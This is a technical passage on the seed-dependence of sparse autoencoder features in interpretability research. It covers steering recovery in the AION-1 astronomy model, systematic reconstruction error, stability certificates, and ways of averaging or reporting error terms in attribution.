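The most detailed evidence on how much the seed affects interventions comes from AION-1, a transformer that estimates the brightness, size and distance of galaxies. One of its inputs is a mask showing where a survey's software detected an object. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that moving the mask by 25 pixels without changing the image typically cut the brightness estimate by 79%.

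Kendiukhov then tried to repair the estimate by adding a vector to the activations halfway through the encoder, with the wrong mask still in place. Recovery is the share of the lost brightness that this restored. The simplest vector was the average activation with correct masks minus the average with displaced masks. Each SAE's vector came from the features that best distinguished correct from displaced masks. All the vectors had the same length.

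Nine of the 15 SAEs covered every combination of three dictionary sizes (2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features) and three sparsity levels (16, 32 and 64 active features). The other six used 32 active features, with two more seeds at each dictionary size.

| Vector added | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| Worst SAE | 26.0% |
| Median SAE | 52.2% |
| Best SAE | 74.7% |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
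| PCA | 68.1–73.4% |

All 15 SAEs beat the random vector, so their features carried information about the mask. But only two beat the difference of means, and only one beat PCA with the same number of components.

Changing only the seed moved recovery by up to 18.4 points. With 2,048 features, the three seeds gave 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. A researcher who trained only one SAE could have concluded, depending on the seed, that this design was nearly as good as the difference of means or much worse. Three seeds are still too few to tell, because their average of 57.4% has a standard error of about 6 points.

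Reconstruction quality didn't predict which SAE would recover the most brightness. The SAE with the best reconstruction left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 53.5% of the brightness. The SAE with the best recovery left 6.7% of the variance unexplained, and only about a tenth of its features were ever active.

The comparison favours the difference of means, which comes directly from the contrast between correct and displaced masks that the test is meant to undo. The random control matches only the length of the edit, and with larger edits it recovered as much as 48%. Kendiukhov also chose features by their activations, not by gradients, and studied one behaviour of one model. Still, better gradients wouldn't remove this variation, because if the features from two seeds have different effects when edited, accurate attributions have to differ too.

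### Stable features can still be the wrong ones

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, BatchTopK and two other SAE designs missed over 90% of the true directions. They still explained about as much of the variance (71%) as TopK, which found many more of those directions.

The gap was widest when all the directions were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because TopK fixes the number of active features for every activation, whereas the other designs have softer limits, which give them more ways to rebuild the same data. But TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, with 9.8% and 9.7% unstable features. Although the datasets differ, these results suggest that two equally stable designs can find very different numbers of true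 directions, because an SAE that learned the same wrong directions every time would still be stable.

A gradient can still accurately predict the effect of an edit along a wrong direction, but it would be a mistake to treat that direction as one of the units that produced the activation.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Šula's patch scores leave out the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. If that part were random, leaving it out would do little harm on average. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of it is systematic. They fitted a linear map B that predicts the error from the original activation:

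e = Bx + n,

where n is whatever the map can't predict. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, and it wasn't mainly correcting for shrinkage.

Some of the predictable error consists of features that a larger SAE would learn. The rest seems harder to remove. If the trend in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B continues, even an extremely wide SAE would leave about 18.6% of the variance unexplained, and about 12.2% would be error that the linear map can't predict. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on this unpredictable part. These SAEs reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable features, so it probably contains fewer undiscovered features.

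Leaving either part out of the activation raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

For attribution, the omitted score is g·e = g·Bx + g·n. The first term can bias a whole set of results, because the SAE makes the same kind of mistake on every input. Suppose an SAE always rebuilds the first coordinate of an activation perfectly but only half of the second, and the gradient is (1, 1). A patch with the activation (4, 0) gets the correct score of 4, but a patch with (0, 4) gets 2 instead of 4. Averaging over more images wouldn't correct this error.

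The bias can be large even if the error accounts for little of the variance. In some language models, activations vary far more along one direction than along all the others combined, and an SAE can get a high reconstruction score just by rebuilding that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left unexplained 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If an output depends mainly on the other directions, the SAE misses about a third of the relevant variation.

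*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) also found that reconstruction quality poorly predicts how well feature effects explain behaviour. Across six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B and three tasks, unexplained variance correlated only weakly (−0.11 to −0.01) with errors in the sign of features' combined effects.

### Why sums can be steadier than feature scores

Suppose two SAEs, A and B, rebuild the same activation:

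x = D_A f_A + b_A + e_A = D_B f_B + b_B + e_B,

where b_A and b_B are the decoder offsets. Rearranging and taking the dot product with g gives

g·D_A f_A − g·D_B f_B = g·(b_B − b_A) + g·(e_B − e_A).

The summed scores can therefore differ only through the offsets and the errors.

For example, take x = (2, 4) and g = (2, 1), with no offsets or errors.

| Dictionary | Directions | Strengths | Derivatives | Feature scores | Sum |
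|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 4 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 4 and 2 | 2.2 and −0.4 | 8.8 and −0.8 | 8 |

With dictionary A, two features contribute equally to the score. With dictionary B, one feature contributes more than the whole score, and the other slightly lowers it. If the model is linear, both descriptions give the exact effect of removing each of their features. A heatmap would show 8 in either case.

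Something similar seems to happen in real SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable features don't reappear individually, the subspace they span is similar from one seed to the next. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in the same plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Summing the scores of the features in such a subspace should give a more repeatable result than scoring them one by one.

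But a reproducible subspace doesn't guarantee reproducible groups of features. When Li tried to replace each feature with the best weighted combination of all the features in another SAE, the number of pairs that passed in layer 6 of DINOv2 rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

Whether sums are steady in practice depends on the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Li's five SAEs for that layer each left 10.4% to 10.5% of the variance unexplained, but errors of the same size can point in different directions. Researchers could test this directly by computing the same heatmap with SAEs trained from several seeds.

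A steady heatmap also wouldn't be evidence for the features, because the sum stays the same whichever features produce it. The sum still contains the raw gradient and any instability in it. The explanations attached to the heatmap are less stable. For example, Šula's feature for fur might split in two after retraining, or merge with a feature for another texture.

### Stability certificates

One response is to prove that a particular finding would still hold with a different dictionary. Tajfar and Tajfar do this for the claim that an SAE has recovered a known true direction, which holds if some direction in its dictionary has an absolute cosine of at least t with the true one. Suppose the highest absolute cosine is c, and a second dictionary has a direction within distance η of the best-matching one, with both scaled to length 1. The second dictionary's highest absolute cosine is then at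 least c − η, so it has also recovered the true direction if c − η is at least t. With c = 0.98 and t = 0.93, the claim is guaranteed to hold if the best-matching direction moves by up to 0.05, or about 3 degrees.

In the tests, no certificate was wrong, but the certificates were useful only for small artificial changes to a dictionary. Between small SAEs trained from three different seeds, they certified none of the recovered features, because the features' directions differed too much.

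The strict threshold accounts for part of the instability. At t = 0.927, 55% of the true directions were recovered by at least one of the three SAEs but not by all of them, although the average best cosine differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds. Each SAE recovered 97–98% of the directions at a threshold of 0.8, but only 22–33% at 0.927. Many directions had best cosines close to 0.927, so small changes moved them across the threshold. The average cosine avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which individual features are reliable.

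A similar guarantee is possible for attribution scores. If a feature's contribution changes from f_k d_k to f′_k d′_k, its score can change by at most ‖g‖ × ‖f_k d_k − f′_k d′_k‖. Like the certificates, this bound requires retraining the SAE to get a second dictionary for comparison.

### Averaging over seeds

Averaging is simplest for summed scores. Averaging g·Df over several SAEs gives the gradient's dot product with their average reconstruction. Errors that vary between seeds partly cancel, but errors that all the SAEs share remain, such as the missing half of the second coordinate in the earlier example.

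Individual features are harder to average across SAEs because many have no counterpart in the others. Researchers can still repeat the whole analysis with each SAE and report how much the results vary. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this by computing feature attributions with SAEs from three seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the extra training made some features less stable again, which suggests that less repeatable directions are useful for reconstruction.

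Other researchers have tried to make training more repeatable. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that both ReLU and TopK SAEs are more similar across seeds when the encoder and decoder are kept aligned. A fair test of such claims must start the runs from different dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs, which build each direction from averages of real activations, had seemed unusually stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the runs being compared had started from identical dictionaries.

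### Reporting the error beside the features

The bias from leaving out the error is easier to fix, because computing g·e takes only one extra dot product. Suppose dictionary B in the earlier example had strengths of 3.9 and 1.9 instead of 4 and 2. Its feature scores would add up to 7.82, and the error, (0.02, 0.14), would have a score of 0.18. Reporting both restores the total of 8. If the decoder's offset is also scored, the total equals g·x for any dictionary.

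Marks and colleagues include error terms in their circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does the same for transcoders, giving each transcoder's reconstruction error its own node. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes attribution graphs with an error node at every token position and layer.

A large error score means that the named features don't account for the result, but a small one doesn't guarantee that they do, because positive and negative parts of the error can cancel. Even an error score of zero wouldn't mean that another seed would find the same features. Dictionaries A and B both rebuild the activation perfectly, yet they divide the attribution score in completely different ways.
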